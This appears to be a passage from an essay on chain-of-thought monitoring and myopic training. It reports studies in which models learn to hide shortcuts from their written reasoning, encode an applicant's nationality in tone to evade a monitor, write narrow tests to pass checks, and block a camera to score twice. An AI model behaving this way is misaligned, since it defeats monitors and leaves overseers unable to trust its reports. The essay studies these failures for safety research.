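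He doubted that the recommendation would survive competition, because he expected readable reasoning to carry a positive alignment tax. He thought researchers would find that training with much more reinforcement learning turned written reasoning into an alien language, or that models performed better when they did not have to think in words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind, or all agree to keep it, and he had little faith in an agreement.

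### Reasoning that nobody grades

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper argued for preserving the readable reasoning that Baker's monitor had relied on, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect what a monitor can learn from that reasoning. Baker was a senior author and Kokotajlo was a coauthor. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-written the May 2023 paper, endorsed the new one.

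They gave two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. The first is based on how the transformer works, the design used by nearly all leading language models. To produce each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes and then reads. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to go through the text, so a model that needs a long plan to cause serious harm may have to write some of it down.

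The second reason is that models often write down their thoughts out of habit, even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because a model might learn to stop. Even when a model has to write, it might leave out the incriminating part or write it in a way people can't understand.

This argument complicates the 2023 comparison because it gives outcome supervision, supposedly the less safe method, an advantage for monitoring. Training that rewards only final answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. Korbak and colleagues cited both the DeepMind and OpenAI papers on process supervision when they warned that shaping a model's reasoning might make it less faithful. But they also feared that enough outcome supervision could make the text drift away from ordinary language, because it does not reward clarity.

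Korbak and colleagues thought process supervision might make models reason more safely and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. In their view, a developer might reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning if process supervision dramatically improved alignment. They also warned that a firm promise never to touch the chain of thought could rule out useful safety methods.

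That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. OpenAI plots the results as a squared geometric mean, which amounts to:

score = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it catches all the real cases but clears none of the innocent ones. One that flags 90% of the real cases and clears 80% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

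Some of the tests use mathematics problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list the methods, and the monitor has to identify from the reasoning which one the model used. PRM800K's labellers never checked which method the model had used.

Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and better still when models thought for longer. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, the monitors' scores rose early in training, and reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce them. That is mild evidence against Habryka's 2023 forecast that end-to-end training would move reasoning out of the text. But we can't tell from two runs what much more training would do, and monitors scored very low on a test of spotting reasoning about flattery.

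OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that thought for longer was often easier to monitor than a larger one that thought briefly. The smaller model needed more computing power for each answer and gave up a little ability, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". Christiano had similarly argued in 2023 for weaker models that do more of their thinking in visible steps. But a developer who cares only about performance has no reason to accept this tradeoff.

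### Grading by accident

Companies that meant to leave reasoning alone did not always succeed. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought during some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out subtler effects, and kept its policy against grading reasoning.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Its reviewer wrote that OpenAI's tests removed about 80% of the extra concern they would otherwise have felt about deploying the models. The remaining worry was about rare confessions. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down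 each time:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts

That is only 15 attempts in a million, but Redwood Research thought a large enough training run might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. OpenAI's monitorability score could stay the same. A monitor would probably still catch the model if it planned a damaging action, but the developers would lose an early sign that its goals were wrong. The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had suppressed something of this kind.

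Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research had criticised Anthropic for this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI's later disclosure showed that this praise was too generous.

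In October 2026, Google reported clearer damage from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task properly, and how often it mentioned them. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

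| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with taking shortcuts | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there would have been 126 by the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the ones the model admitted to fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved while it was getting worse. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less.

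How easily a model can disguise its reasoning may depend on which company built it. OpenAI found its results reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. But Cheng pointed out that Google's models generally have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

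Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its answers, to test whether the word would also become rarer in its reasoning. Redwood Research's reviewer thought that this kind of spillover, which researchers had already observed, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

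### A wrong step and a bad intention

In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI penalised a model for revealing that it meant to cheat, whereas in 2023 the company's labellers had marked down bad mathematics. Readers can check a line of algebra without knowing anything about who wrote it, so they can rely on a valid proof even if the model wrote it only to avoid a bad mark. But a model that is penalised for revealing its plan to tamper with a test can avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out. It may then still tamper with the test, and readers will have lost the evidence that it planned to.

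Step labels could still encourage a model to hide how it reached an answer. Take the pupil who solved (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4 by setting each factor equal to 4. To please a grader, the pupil could do that privately, then write only:

x = 1 gives 4 × 1 = 4

x = −2 gives 1 × 4 = 4

Both lines are true, and together they show that the answers are right, because a quadratic has at most two roots. The grader would have no reason to mark anything down, but would never learn that the pupil believes a false rule. This doesn't matter to a teacher who only wants the right roots, but the missing line about the rule would have been the most useful one for a teacher who wants to know how the pupil will handle the next equation.

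DeepMind's 2022 experiment is some evidence that grading for correctness does less harm. After reinforcement learning against a PRM, reasoning error was about the same as when the PRM was used only to choose among solutions. If the model had learned to write bad steps that the PRM scored highly, the human readers should have found many more errors. But these were short answers to school problems, and the readers could judge only what the model wrote, so the experiment could not detect a false rule that the model used but did not write down.

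OpenAI's later policy is against directly grading chains of thought when training reasoning models. It makes no exception for correctness, so it would cover the reward for "each correct step of reasoning" that OpenAI's 2023 announcement described. Korbak and colleagues also listed rewards for valid reasoning steps among the pressures that might make reasoning less faithful. OpenAI's and Google's results make that worry reasonable, but neither company tested whether training on step labels has this effect. The results weaken the 2023 claim that rewarding approved reasoning makes a model easier to oversee, but they do not refute the narrower claim that it produces fewer mistakes for an overseer to find.

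Developers may also be able to reward reasoning for being informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models explicitly for this made their behaviour easier to predict from their chains of thought, including in models whose reasoning had become less informative. The training also made the reasoning more faithful. The researchers do not know whether the gains would last through further training or if a model tried to evade monitoring, and they note that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

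This kind of training is closer to what OpenAI hoped for in 2023 than leaving reasoning alone is, because it is used to improve oversight. The important change is that it rewards reasoning for helping someone predict what the model will do, even if what it reveals is unwelcome, rather than for looking right to a labeller.

### What myopic training gained

The best experimental evidence that process-based feedback can make AI safer comes from myopic training, the method Byrnes criticised in 2023. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues tested it against cheating that requires more than one action. In their version, MONA, an action earns any immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. In the two experiments with language models, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same feedback on every step, so the only difference was whether later rewards counted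 toward earlier actions.

**Programming.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. For instance, if the task were to recognise prime numbers, the model could write ten correct tests that all used primes, then a program that always answered yes. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat this way. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. The myopically trained model earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

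Myopic training did worse on the training reward but better on the unseen tests, so its alignment tax was positive by the first measure and negative by the second. A developer without good independent tests would have seen only the positive tax.

The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while checking whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

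Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model signaled the applicant's nationality through its tone. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model wrote that these figures gave her a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that they left her "very little disposable income". The monitor did not object to either version. Myopic training produced a model that ignored nationality and scored about as well as possible without it. The measured drawback was lower accuracy than under ordinary training, which gained the difference by breaking the rule.

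These results cast doubt on the idea that feedback on each step is enough to keep a model honest, because the models that cheated also had that feedback. Preventing an early action from earning credit for a later success stopped the cheating.

They also complicate the advice to leave reasoning alone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone, probably because it had been reluctant to mention nationality before training began. The reward for the final decision was enough to produce a hidden code in readable text.

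The protection depended on where the overseer's estimate came from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The model learned to send that copy the same hidden signals. *Math-Shepherd* makes its step labels in much the same way, so such labels would undo the protection.

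**Blocking a camera.** The third experiment used a simple grid in which a program earned a reward for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one block, but the program could put the other block in front of the camera and score twice. The program learned to do this if it planned far enough ahead, but not if it was myopic. With less accurate estimates of future usefulness, it had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers still found a planning distance at which it succeeded without cheating.

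Myopic training does not stop cheating that takes only one action. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues thought such tricks were usually easier to catch. But they advised against using the method on current systems and preferred better monitoring for those. They also accepted that myopic training would probably never have found AlphaGo's 37th move.

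The experiments also did not measure the huge tax that Byrnes predicted for long projects. The language models took only two steps, on tasks that the designers understood. In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated the overseer's estimates from a program that already behaved correctly.
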